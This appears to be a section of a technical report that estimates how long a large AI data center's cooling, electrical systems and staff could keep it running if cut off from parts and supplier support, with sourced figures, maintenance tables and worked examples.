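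Coolant picks up heat in fine channels inside the cold plates, the metal plates fixed to the processors, and leaves each server through hoses with quick connectors. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes temperature and flow sensors and control valves on each rack's branch of the pipes. The coolant distribution unit (CDU) then passes the heat to the building's water, which carries it to chillers, evaporative towers or dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators with fans.

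Cold plates usually capture 70–80% of the heat, according to *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023), a report for the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute. Fans blow the rest into the room, so a liquid-cooled hall also needs air cooling.

### How soon a rack overheats

Davis and Bizo estimate that if the coolant stops flowing, chips must slow down after seconds with ordinary cold plates, after 30 to 60 seconds in designs where the coolant boils, and after minutes in servers submerged in a tank of liquid.

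ASHRAE is an American engineering society that publishes much of the industry's cooling guidance. Its call for research proposals, *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, reports that fully loaded servers began to slow about 30 seconds after losing liquid flow. Air-cooled data centers typically had at least a minute, and often several. The liquid-cooled servers were rated at 160 watts or less, far below today's, so a modern rack probably has less time. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second, though Vertiv sells the backup power it recommends.

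The time is short because the equipment holds little coolant. Trane Technologies (2025) lists a one-megawatt CDU that holds 79 litres and pumps about 1,490 litres a minute, enough to move its full volume every 3.2 seconds. If the building's water stopped but the pumps kept running, a megawatt of heat would warm those 79 litres by about 3°C a second. Coolant in the pipes and racks would slow the rise somewhat.

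Chips normally protect themselves by slowing down and then switching off, so a cooling failure usually reduces or stops their output without damaging them. But no technician can respond in 30 seconds, so standby pumps have to start automatically. Chillers take longer to restart. ACHR News' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off* describes a model in which one cooling plant took eight and a half minutes to regain full capacity after a power cut. Some sites keep cooling running in the meantime with tanks of cold water and battery-powered pumps.

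### What needs servicing, and how often

Most large sites now fill their coolant loops with PG25, a mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, according to *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (Davis, 2026). The glycol keeps microbes from growing, and small amounts of corrosion inhibitors protect the metal. Purified water carries heat better and is easier to pump, but it picks up contaminants and metal from the equipment more readily.

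The most detailed testing schedule for PG25 comes from a draft for the Open Compute Project, a group in which data center operators and suppliers share designs. The draft, Yaroch and Miller's *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, recommends testing the coolant on site every quarter and in a laboratory every year. On site, staff check that the coolant is clear, that it is 24–29% glycol, and that its pH is between 8.0 and 10.5. The laboratory also measures the inhibitors, as well as dissolved metals, which are a sign of corrosion. Copper and iron should each stay below two parts per million.

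The equipment that removes the remaining heat also needs regular maintenance. The manual *InRow RD 10 kW Air Cooled Operation and Maintenance* lists routine jobs that include cleaning or replacing air filters and checking the cooling coil every six months. Vertiv's *System Operation and Maintenance* gives the same interval for checking refrigerant pipes.

In the table below, the intervals for coolant, air filters and refrigerant pipes follow these documents. The others are typical practice and vary by product.

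| Part | Usual service | Effect of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant and inhibitors | Site test every quarter, laboratory test every year | Corrosion or microbial growth |
| Coolant filters | Replace or clean when pressure across them rises | Less flow, or dirtier coolant |
| Pump seals and bearings | Check for leaks and noise, replace after some years of running | The pump leaks or seizes |
| Hoses, seals and quick connectors | Inspect regularly, replace with age | Leaks, or debris in the coolant |
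| Valves and sensors | Test and recalibrate about once a year | Wrong flow, false alarms or missed faults |
| Room fans and air filters | Clean filters every one to three months, check coils every six | Hotter network cards and drives |
| Chiller compressors and refrigerant | Check pipes every six months, service the compressor about once a year | Less cooling, then a shutdown |
| Dry cooler fans and fins | Clean about once or twice a year | Too little cooling on hot days |
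| Cooling-tower water | Add chemicals continuously, test about weekly | Mineral scale, slime and corrosion |

It is hard to predict when hoses and seals will fail. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, warns that parts can meet their specification when new and still fail early, because heat or the coolant gradually changes the rubber and plastic. Davis and Bizo say that when a leak inside a server gets water on the electronics, the hardware typically has to be replaced, and the repair may require shutting down every server on the loop. They also say leaks become more likely with frequent maintenance, so a site that stops opening its coolant loops removes one cause of leaks.

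### Where the guidance conflicts

The manuals disagree on what counts as neglect. Lenovo and IBM's *Water cooling system specification and requirements* give almost the same instructions for loops filled with treated water, down to the same brand of chemicals, but with different numbers:

| | Lenovo | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Target for azole, which protects copper | 100 parts per million | 40 parts per million |
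| Azole test | Every quarter | Every year |
| Bacteria count at which staff add biocide | 100 per millilitre | 1,000 per millilitre |

A loop with 50 parts per million of azole and 500 bacteria per millilitre would fail Lenovo's standard on both counts and pass IBM's. Both companies specify a filter that catches particles down to 50 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), while Yaroch and Miller want 5 to 25 microns. Yaroch and Miller also list a plastic called FEP as acceptable for coolant loops, but Lenovo bans it. Davis expects firm agreement to take years.

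Estimates of how long coolant lasts are just as imprecise. Yaroch and Miller note that suppliers typically don't guarantee any lifespan. One supplier, Alliance Chemical (2026), says its propylene glycol coolant typically lasts five years or more in a closed loop if the system stays clean and customers test the coolant yearly. Its blog post *OAT vs NOAT vs HOAT Inhibitor Chemistry for Data Center Cooling* suggests replacement at six years, but warns that the wrong inhibitor can cause leaks or blockages in the second or third year. Microsoft expects one fill near Atlanta to last six years or more, which is at the optimistic end of this range.

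So missing one quarterly test isn't a failure. It means that nobody would notice if something had begun to go wrong.

A parts cut-off should be manageable if the site has stocked coolant, inhibitors and filters. Sites with reusable metal filters can wash them. A support cut-off could be harder to manage, because Yaroch and Miller advise operators to adjust the chemistry only under the supplier's guidance. Staff would need their own test equipment and a record of each loop's volume and contents to work out the right dose.

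### How neglected coolant slows the chips

Lenovo calls failure to maintain the fluid the largest contributor to failures in liquid-cooled systems. The damage usually builds up in this order:

1. The inhibitors run down, and the coolant can no longer neutralize the acids that form as glycol breaks down.
2. The coolant corrodes metal surfaces. If someone has topped it up with too much water, bacteria and fungi may grow as well.
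3. Corrosion and growth release particles, which fill the filters and collect in the cold plates' fine channels.
4. Less coolant gets through, the chips run hotter, and eventually they slow down to protect themselves.

Corrosion can also eat pinholes in copper tubes. Lenovo and IBM both say this kind of corrosion typically causes leaks after about two years.

Chip temperatures may stay normal for most of this time. As Electronic Design's *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* explains, the control system responds to a partial blockage by opening valves and running the pumps faster. The earlier signs are elsewhere:

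- Pressure across the filter rises although the flow is the same.
- The pumps run faster to deliver the same flow.
- One server or rack gets less coolant than its neighbours, even if total flow looks normal.
- Acidity, inhibitor levels or dissolved metals drift in the test results.

Lenovo says fungi can block cold plates without showing up in the water, so falling flow may be the first sign of them.

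Because pressure also rises when the pumps deliver more coolant, Electronic Design suggests dividing the pressure drop by the square of the flow. If the result rises while the coolant's temperature and the valve settings are the same, the path is getting harder to pump through. Suppose that this resistance grows by 2% a month and that the pumps can produce 50% more pressure than they did at the start. They can hide the problem for

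ln(1.5) / ln(1.02) ≈ 20 months.

After that, the flow starts to fall, at first by only about 1% a month. An operator who monitored only chip temperatures would have missed 20 months of warning.

New loops can deteriorate much faster. Yaroch and Miller expect frequent filter changes after installation, because construction leaves metal shavings and other debris in the pipes. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* describes two more early problems from a May 2026 ASHRAE bulletin. Welding damages the protective film on stainless steel, and unless the builders restore it, iron gets into the coolant and fouls the cold plates. Trapped air may also cause trouble weeks after startup, when heavy use first warms the coolant enough to release it. A site that lost its suppliers at this stage would use up filters much faster than an established one.

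### Air cooling, dry coolers and towers

Air cooling holds up best without maintenance. Air needs no chemical treatment and does no damage when it leaks, and one dead fan usually affects only one server. Dust builds up in filters and coils, but slowly in a clean building. But air can't cool the densest racks. Davis and Bizo describe anything above 20 kilowatts as high power, and a GB200 rack draws about 120.

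A closed liquid loop with dry coolers comes next. It doesn't use up water, and its outdoor equipment is mostly fans and metal fins. The coolant has to keep moving because deposits and bacteria build up in standing fluid, according to a Vertiv manual. A site that switched off some racks to save them for later would need to keep their coolant circulating or drain and dry the loop.

Chillers add compressors, refrigerant and more controls, all of which can fail. Sites that can cool servers with warm water depend less on chillers. Lenovo describes systems that supply their servers with water above 40°C. Dry coolers can provide water at that temperature without a compressor in more climates than they can provide colder water.

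Evaporative towers need the most attention. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing a megawatt of heat takes roughly 1,500 litres an hour, or 36,000 litres a day. The minerals stay behind. If the system holds 20,000 litres per megawatt, it evaporates that volume every 13 or 14 hours, each time adding as much dissolved mineral as the water started with. Towers normally prevent a buildup by automatically draining and replacing some of the water. They also need chemicals against scale, corrosion and microbes, and Lenovo notes that fungi commonly grow at the waterline in tower basins.

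The times below are rough judgments for equipment in good condition at the cut-off, with electricity still available and nobody doing any upkeep.

| Design | What runs short first | Time before cooling suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Air cooling with dry coolers | Clean filters and coils | One to several years |
| Closed liquid loop with dry coolers | Clean filters and coolant | Several months to three years |
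| Closed liquid loop with chillers | The same, or a compressor or refrigerant | Several months to two years |
| Any of these with evaporative towers | Treatment chemicals | Weeks to months |
| Evaporative towers without a water supply | Water | Hours to days |

### How redundancy, cold weather and lower load buy time

Davis reports that large liquid-cooled sites commonly have one or two more CDUs than they need, but the parts inside each unit are less likely to have backups. Small CDUs built into a single rack may have a spare pump, but a second CDU is uncommon. Google's CDUs, which have redundant pumps, have had 99.999% uptime across 2,000 groups of TPUs since 2020, according to the trade publication Data Center Post. That is about five minutes of downtime a year, but Google has technicians to replace a failed pump before the next one fails. Data Center Post also reports that in some early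 CDUs, a single valve, pump or controller can stop a whole loop.

Extra coolant distribution units don't help with bad coolant. If they share a loop, the same fluid runs through all of them, and a blocked cold plate stays blocked whichever pump is running.

Dry coolers remove more heat in cold weather, roughly in proportion to the difference between the temperatures of the water and the outside air. If engineers size the coolers for 45°C water on a 35°C day, the difference is 10°C. On a 15°C day it is 30°C, and a third of the coolers can remove the same amount of heat. A site could lose half its dry coolers over the winter without losing any output, and then have too few in June. The estimate of how long the site keeps working could therefore change by half a year depending on the month of the cut-off.

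Reducing the load helps at every stage. If a power cap cuts the chips' heat by 27%, the coolant can flow 27% more slowly and still warm up by the same amount. The pressure needed falls with the square of the flow, so the path's resistance could rise by 88% before the pumps had to supply the original pressure again. In the earlier example, where resistance grows by 2% a month, that adds about 32 months to the original 20. Most power caps gain less than this through longer chip life. An operator can also wait to set the cap until the pumps are close to their limit, because cooling blockages, unlike wear inside a chip, do little lasting harm as long as the chips stay cool.

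### Example: a hall that nobody services

Suppose a hall has six coolant distribution units (CDUs) on one shared loop, and any five can cool it at full load. Nobody changes a filter, tests the coolant or repairs a pump, but the power stays on and the outdoor dry coolers have enough spare capacity to last. The hall can no longer cool its full load once a second CDU fails or the pumps run out of spare pressure, whichever comes first.

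If each CDU has a chance *S* of still working after a given time, the chance that at least five of the six work is

*S*⁶ + 6*S*⁵(1 − *S*).

This falls to one half when *S* is about 0.736. If the CDUs fail independently at a constant rate of 20% a year, that takes 18 months, and at 10% a year it takes 37 months. Both rates are assumptions and cover only failures that a person must fix.

The example again assumes that the pumps start with 50% extra pressure. It also assumes three rates of growth in resistance, to represent a dirty new loop, an ordinary one and a very clean one.

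| Condition of the loop | Growth in resistance | Pumps reach their limit | Second CDU fails (even odds) | First lost capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, with debris, all coolant passing through the filters | 10% a month | 4 months | 18 months | About 4 months |
| Established, ordinary condition | 2% a month | 20 months | 18 months | About 18 months |
| Established, very clean, reliable CDUs | 1% a month | 41 months | 37 months | About 37 months |

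The range is about 4 to 37 months. For a hall that has already run for a year or more, 18 months is a reasonable middle estimate, though there is still a 10% chance that the second CDU fails within six months. The 37-month figure also requires the coolant to stay in good condition for three years without a test, which is plausible based on suppliers' estimates but not guaranteed. In all three cases, leaks and blockages in individual servers could take a few machines out of use earlier.

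The first loss of computing output may be small. When the second CDU fails, the remaining four can remove 80% of the full heat load, and remote operators could cap the chips' power to match. If power fell with the cube of clock speed, a 20% power cut would slow the chips by only about 7%. The real slowdown would be somewhat larger, but the hall might still deliver about 90% of its original output. At a 20% annual failure rate, the third CDU would fail on average 15 months after the second, leaving enough cooling for 60% of the original heat load.

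If each coolant distribution unit (CDU) served its own racks instead of a shared loop, the first CDU to fail would stop the racks it served. A blocked loop is worse than a failed CDU because it affects all the racks and the blockage keeps worsening.

These figures are for a hall without staff. Technicians with enough filters could probably avoid the four-month case, since changing a filter undoes most of the added resistance before debris reaches the cold plates. If they also had spare pumps and seals, they could keep restoring the sixth CDU, and the hall's cooling would last until those spares ran out or the coolant wore out.

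## What the electrical system needs

When coolant pumps lose power, they stop, and so do the chips they cool. Some electrical equipment carries the site's power continuously, so machines stop as soon as it fails. Other equipment, such as batteries and backup generators, is needed only when the supply fails. A site could lose all its backup and keep running at full output until the next power disturbance.

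### From the grid to the rack

Power reaches a large site at high voltage, often over 100,000 volts. The switchgear sits between the transformers and the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Its cabinets of heavy switches and circuit breakers divide the power among the halls. Protective relays detect faults and trip the breakers. After the UPS, floor-level distribution units and thick metal conductors called busbars carry the power to the racks. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes this path as far as the processor, which runs on about one volt.

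In the common double-conversion design of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), all the power constantly flows through electronics that turn alternating current into direct current and back again, while the batteries supply power only when the grid fails. If the electronics fail, a switch normally sends grid power around them, so the servers keep running but have no protection against a grid failure.

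The figures below reflect typical practice for equipment in a cool, clean room and vary by product. Most of the shorter lifetimes show when to replace a part before it fails.

| Equipment | When it matters | Usual upkeep | Typical life | Can the site bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Every second | Test the oil yearly for moisture and dissolved gases | 25–40 years | Only if another transformer can take its load |
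| Breakers and relays | Every second | Inspect and test every one to six years | 20–30 years | Yes, through a parallel breaker. Running without protection risks fire |
| Busbar joints | Every second | Scan for hot spots yearly, tighten if needed | Decades | No, staff must switch off that section |
| UPS capacitors and fans | Every second in double conversion | Replace on schedule | 5–10 years | Yes, but the next disturbance stops the servers |
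| Lead-acid UPS batteries | When the supply fails | Test every three to six months | 3–6 years | Yes, at the same risk |
| Lithium UPS batteries | When the supply fails | Monitor electronically | 8–15 years | Yes, at the same risk |
| Battery units in racks | When the supply fails | Monitor electronically | 5–10 years | Yes, but that rack loses its backup |

### Transformers and switchgear

Transformers last for decades but are hard to replace. Cummins' *Market trends shaping data center strategy in the age of AI* (2026) says that transformers, switchgear and generators often take 12 to 36 months to arrive. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that average waits for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. A parts cut-off therefore makes little difference in its first year to a site that loses a transformer, because a replacement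 would probably not have arrived by then anyway.

A connected spare transformer makes it much less likely that a site will have too few. Suppose a site needs four substation transformers and each has a 1% chance of failing permanently in any year. If the site has exactly four, the chance of having fewer than four working within five years is 18%, and a connected fifth reduces it to about 2%.

This assumes that the transformers fail independently and that the site can switch the load between them. In 2025 a transformer fire at a substation cut off power to London's Heathrow Airport, even though the airport had three supply routes according to the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency. Moisture in the transformer's insulation most likely caused the fire. Regular oil tests can detect moisture, and staff with the right equipment can dry and filter the oil without replacing the transformer.

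Busbar joints can loosen as they heat up and cool down. A loose joint has more electrical resistance, so it gets hotter and may loosen further. An infrared camera can show the hot spot, and a technician can usually fix the joint with a wrench if the problem is caught early.

### UPS batteries and fires

UPS batteries age even if the grid never fails. A large lead-acid UPS might connect 40 battery blocks in series to form a string, and one dead block can disable the whole string. If 2% of blocks die each year, only 45% of strings will be intact after a year (0.98⁴⁰). Parallel strings help, and technicians can move working blocks from broken strings to repair others. Without that work, a site could lose most of its battery backup within a year.

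Backup equipment can also cause outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a survey of operators who had had major power outages, in which 39% named UPS failure as a common cause, 34% named the switches that transfer the load between the grid and backup power, and 28% named generators. In a separate survey, half of operators had had an outage with some impact in the past three years, and power was the main cause of 45% of the most recent ones. If outages come at a constant rate, operators average roughly one power-related outage every ten years. These operators could still get parts and service, so a site cut off from both would probably have outages more often.

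Some of these failures are fires. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* uses data from the Energy Incident Register, which collects public reports. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026), a Russian summary of that article, gives eight incidents worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 by mid-October 2026. Of the 93 incidents since 2010, 52 involved fire or overheating. UPS and battery rooms accounted for 22 of the 93 and backup generators for 15.

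Soon afterward the register grew to 174 incidents, but the number from 2024 or later rose only from 47 to 50. Almost all the additions were older incidents that had been missing from the register, so the long-term increase is smaller than it first seemed. The rise since 2024 remains, but it may be partly because so many new data centers have been built. Even if the world had only 5,000 data centers, 20 incidents a year would be a rate of 0.4% per site per year.

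A fire is therefore unlikely in any one year, but a cut-off site might not be able to replace the equipment it destroys. Where the grid is reliable, operators may do better to disconnect batteries well past their service life, because they offer little protection and can still burn. Some fire risk would remain, since other electrical equipment can also burn. A May 2025 fire at a data center in Hillsboro, Oregon, initially looked like a battery fire, but investigators traced it to a UPS power cabinet, according to Risk Logic's *Data Center Electrical Fire Protection* (2026).

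### Why AI's power demand swings

Large training jobs alternate between calculation and communication. Thousands of GPUs do this nearly in step, so the jobs' power demand swings. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and seven while communicating. In one power record they used for testing, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds, which would amount to 1.4 million dips a year.

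Faults cause even sharper changes. In a record that Jensen and colleagues scaled up to a 40-megawatt cluster, a computing fault made power fall at 194 megawatts a second. A fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would need one and a half to three minutes to follow a drop from 35 megawatts to 7.

At a site that makes its own power, a few machines take all the strain that many generators would share on a large grid. Siemens Energy's *Impact of AI workload and E Statcom as a mitigation measure* (2025) links the type of damage to the speed of the swings in power demand. Swings that repeat five to 55 times a second can match the natural frequencies at which a turbine's shaft twists, so that each swing adds to the last. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, gives the same range and warns that the shaft may eventually fail from fatigue.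 Swings slower than one every two seconds, like the 22-second dips, cause fatigue through repeated heating and mechanical strain. In *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) propose a way to calculate how large a data center's swings can be before they cause too much fatigue in nearby turbines.

Smoothing reduces the swings before they reach this equipment. Microsoft and its partners have developed three methods: software that gives GPUs extra work during lulls, power limits that the GPUs enforce themselves, and on-site energy storage. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software of the first type that operators can turn on with a single setting. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes another method, starting jobs a few seconds apart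 so that their peaks don't coincide.

The software methods need no spare parts, so a cut-off site could use them after its smoothing batteries wore out. Extra work wastes electricity, but it may also reduce strain on the chips' solder by keeping their temperature steadier. Software can't smooth every swing in power, though, because a crash that stops the training job may stop the extra work too.

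### Evidence of early wear

Power equipment is wearing out much sooner than expected, according to *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg article that Fortune republished in August. Some operators had to replace smoothing batteries after months or even weeks. Cranks broke off in small gas engines. Turbines cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, according to an unnamed source, and at much smaller data centers in the UK. Malik reports that cooling systems are also wearing out early, but gives no specific case.

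Malik interviewed more than three dozen people, and almost all of them said the strain was evident. The article relies on these interviews, not equipment counts, so it gives no failure rates. Several of the people quoted sell equipment that smooths power. Someone involved in financing data centers told Malik that some sites were running closer to 80% of the time, while their investors had expected near-constant operation. If so, those sites would miss a 90% output threshold even with all their suppliers available, though the article doesn't show how much of the downtime was caused by power swings.

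Jensen and colleagues are much more optimistic about batteries designed to smooth power swings. In their simulation, a lithium battery would take about 60 years to fall to 80% of its original capacity under one real training load, and about ten years under a load with deeper, more frequent swings. Their design keeps the battery about half charged, and each swing uses less than 1% of its capacity. They tested it on a ten-kilowatt prototype rather than a whole data center, so the 60-year figure is a long extrapolation.

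Design probably explains most of the difference between weeks and decades. A typical UPS battery stays fully charged and holds only a few minutes of power for rare emergencies, so 1.4 million swings a year could wear it out quickly. Using it for smoothing may also leave it partly empty when the grid fails. A site that expects a cut-off should use separate batteries for smoothing and backup, and check how its generators and batteries have aged before relying on the lifetimes in the table.

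### Backup generators

Emergency generators usually have enough diesel on site for one to three days. At a typical 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running entirely on diesel would burn about 6.5 million litres a day, or roughly 200 tanker loads. Fortune (2026) reports that historic floods in Texas in 2025 forced data centers onto diesel and kept repair crews away.

If the grid stays up, the age of the generators' diesel is more of a problem than its quantity. Untreated diesel typically keeps for six to 12 months before it starts to form sludge, and microbes can grow in any water at the bottom of the tank. With filtering and additives, the fuel can last several years. Operators commonly test each generator by running it under partial load for about half an hour a month. A year of these tests uses only about 5% of a two-day fuel supply, so skipping them would save little.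 The tests can reveal problems such as a dead starter battery, which is cheap to replace but can keep a generator from starting.

Emergency diesel generators can't replace the grid long term, even with unlimited fuel. Many need new oil and filters after 250 to 500 running hours, which is 10 to 21 days of continuous use.

### Sites that make their own power

Some AI data centers run permanently on their own gas turbines or gas engines. If one of these machines fails and there is no spare, the site immediately loses that machine's output. When a machine needs maintenance depends mainly on its running hours, and one that never stops runs for about 730 hours a month. The intervals below are typical and assume that the gas supply continues, but manufacturers' figures differ widely.

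| Machine | Work due | Running hours | Months of continuous running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engine | Change oil and filters | 1,000–2,000 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Gas engine | Replace spark plugs | 2,000–4,000 | 2.7–5.5 |
| Gas engine | Overhaul cylinder heads | 20,000–30,000 | 27–41 |
| Gas engine | Full overhaul | About 60,000 | About 82 |
| Gas turbine | Inspect the inside with a camera | 4,000–8,000 | 5.5–11 |
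| Gas turbine | Replace or refurbish the hottest parts | 24,000–32,000 | 33–44 |
| Gas turbine | Full overhaul | 48,000–64,000 | 66–88 |

Turbines also need new air filters, usually once or twice a year and more often in dusty places.

Operators can store oil, filters and spark plugs fairly easily, but they need a lot of them. Gas engines burn some of their lubricating oil, typically about 0.2 grams per kilowatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt plant would burn nearly 150 tonnes a month, in addition to the oil it needs for regular changes. Without these supplies, an engine plant could have trouble running within a few months.

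The hottest turbine parts are much harder to obtain, because the blades and combustion parts need special alloys and coatings that few companies can make. Many countries would have to import them. A site with new turbines and enough filters would be due to replace these parts after about three years. It could keep running after that, but with a growing risk that a broken blade would wreck the turbine. If power swings doubled the wear from each running hour, the parts would be due for replacement after 16 to 22 months.

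Spare generators let a site run longer. Tom's Hardware says that AI sites with their own power need at least one spare, and ideally a second so that one can be in maintenance while another is broken. After a cut-off, the site could shut down a spare generator to save its running hours, or take parts from it. Generators of the same age will still be due for major overhauls at about the same time unless operators give them different workloads.

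A solar site avoids engine overhauls but depends on large batteries. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) finds that the batteries degrade slowly, but even oversized systems need replacement modules to maintain their capacity at a reasonable cost.

### Example: running without a UPS

Suppose that a site on a working grid has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, and that its UPS is out of service. A server's power supplies can bridge a gap of only about one or two hundredths of a second, so a longer interruption or a deep voltage dip stops everything. The expected number of full stops each year is

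stops = disturbances per year × share severe enough to stop the servers.

Incidents in Virginia and Texas suggest that a site without a UPS would sometimes stop even when the grid had not collapsed. In July 2024 a fault on one transmission line in Northern Virginia made 60 data centers drop off the grid, according to Power Magazine, and a second such incident followed in less than a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a later case in which a minor fault in Virginia sent over three gigawatts of data centers to backup power. In Texas, data centers have suddenly left the grid 30 times since 2020, according to Bisnow, citing Reuters. These counts cover whole regions and include only events large enough to affect the grid, so they don't give a rate for one site.

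The example assumes that 40% of disturbances stop the servers and that each full stop loses eight hours of output, including work lost since the last checkpoint. It also assumes that after each stop, 0.5% of servers need two hours of a technician's time and 0.1% need a new part. Sudden stops can break old power supplies and drives that would have kept working if they had stayed on. Operators rarely publish how often this happens, so these shares are guesses.

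| Disturbances a year | Expected full stops | Output lost | Technician hours | New parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.07% | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4% | 500 | 50 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.8% | 2,500 | 250 |

If stops are independent, the site with two disturbances a year has a 45% chance of a year with no full stop. Ten disturbances would take about a quarter of one full-time technician's year, and the 50 new parts would be few compared with the 1,000 GPUs the site would lose at a 1% annual failure rate. This site would therefore lose little output without a UPS unless disturbances were very common or each restart took days. If nobody were on site, the servers that needed attention would stay off. At 20 stops a year, about 10% of the site's servers would be off within a year.

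Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that Microsoft's site near Atlanta, where the GPUs have no UPS or generators, has 636 megawatts of computing equipment and cost $24.1 billion. Microsoft says the site's power can be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes without power each year. For a site without a UPS, the number of interruptions matters much more than their total length. If each interruption loses eight hours of work, a single 53-minute outage would reduce the year's output by about 0.1%, while the same 53 minutes split into more than 300 ten-second outages would reduce it by more than a quarter.

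## How many people a site needs, and what happens without them

Spare filters, oil and GPUs are useful only if somebody is there to fit them, so a site's endurance also depends on its staff.

### How many people work at a large AI site

Job figures for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs computers for OpenAI, range from 57 to nearly 1,700. The lowest figure is a guaranteed minimum, and local officials expected 100 jobs from the first phase alone, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) gives about 300 for the finished campus. Oracle promises the highest figure in a fact sheet (2025), but it includes a possible 600-megawatt expansion nearby.

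Dividing jobs by power makes sites easier to compare. The Abilene campus is planned to reach 1,200 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics. Oracle also promises more than 1,600 jobs in Shackelford County, Texas, where Epoch AI expects 1,400 megawatts of computing equipment. That is more than 1.1 jobs per megawatt of computing equipment. Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) estimates that about 7,600 people worked in Virginia's data centers in 2024.

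| Site | Permanent jobs | Megawatts | People per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, lower figure | 300 | 1,200 | 0.25 |
| Abilene with expansion, higher figure | 1,700 | 1,800 | 0.9 |
| Shackelford County | 1,600 | 1,400 (computing equipment only) | 1.1 |
| All data centers in Virginia | 7,600 | 5,050 | 1.5 |

Oracle has a reason to promise many jobs because it wants local support. Food & Water Watch has a reason to find few jobs because it wants a moratorium on new data centers, yet its ratio is the highest in the table. Virginia has many older and smaller data centers, which probably need more people per megawatt than a giant new campus.

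Announcements from other companies fit the lower half of the range. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, reports more than 300 permanent jobs at Meta's site in El Paso and "hundreds" at a two-gigawatt Microsoft site in Pecos, Texas. If Microsoft hires 500 people there, the site will have 0.25 people per megawatt.

At 0.25 to 1.1 people per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site would have 250 to 1,100 staff. A site with 100,000 of the newest GPUs uses roughly 300 megawatts, so it would have about 75 to 330 staff. Far fewer would be on site at any moment. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled day and night takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If a site had 300 staff, all working in shifts, about 60 would be present at 3 a.m.

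Data center companies told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. If a contractor's head office joined other companies in refusing to serve the site, its workers might have to leave, even though they live nearby.

### Which skills are hard to replace

JLARC lists facilities workers, engineers, computer staff, tradespeople and security guards among the operating staff, but doesn't give the number of each. The split below is a rough judgment for a site with 300 people, and the training times are typical for someone new to the work.

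| Role | People | Time to train a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Server and network technicians | 110 | Weeks for simple repairs, a year or more for difficult diagnosis |
| Mechanical and electrical staff | 90 | Weeks for filters and inspections, about four years for an electrician |
| Security, storeroom and cleaning | 70 | Days to weeks |
| Controls and network engineers, managers | 30 | Several years |

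A site also relies on visiting specialists from manufacturers to overhaul turbines, service chillers and repair UPS electronics. It may see each of them only a few times a year. If support were cut off, the site would lose these specialists first. Their absence would do little harm in most weeks, but a great deal if a chiller's compressor failed.

Electricians are already scarce. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that electricians in Abilene are leaving for other sites that pay at least three times as much. The report is about construction, but the people who maintain switchgear come from the same trade. A site could therefore lose some of its most valuable staff to a better-paying competitor, even without an embargo.

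### A technician's week

Most of a server technician's work arrives as tickets, each with a location, a suspected part and an instruction. The instruction usually starts with the simplest fix that might work. For a suspected processor fault, Google's order is to reseat the processor, then replace it, then replace the motherboard, according to Wen and colleagues. In a liquid-cooled rack, the technician may have to shut the server down, disconnect its coolant hoses and slide out a heavy tray to reach the part. The server then has to pass hours of tests, so the technician moves on to another ticket and may return to this server the next day.

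Between tickets, technicians inspect fibre ends under a small microscope and clean them, replace fans and drives whose failure didn't stop a server, and send broken parts back under warranty. They also walk the halls looking for drips, warning lights and cables under strain. Mechanical and electrical staff make their own rounds of the pumps, filters and switchgear.

### About 20 hands-on fixes per 1,000 servers a month

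The failure rates from earlier sections give a rough estimate of how many tickets need a person. The estimate assumes eight GPUs and eight network cards per server, with one link per card. It also assumes that a technician was needed each time a Delta server lost contact with a GPU, and that every failed drive, power supply, memory module or network card needs replacing.

| Fault that stops a server | Evidence | Fixes per 1,000 servers a month | Of these, fixes that use a part |
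|---|---|---|---|
| GPU unreachable or dead | Delta's A100s | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| Link between network card and switch | Alibaba, with the industry rate for dead transceivers | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Network card, drive, power supply or memory | Llama 3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Total | | about 17 | about 8 |

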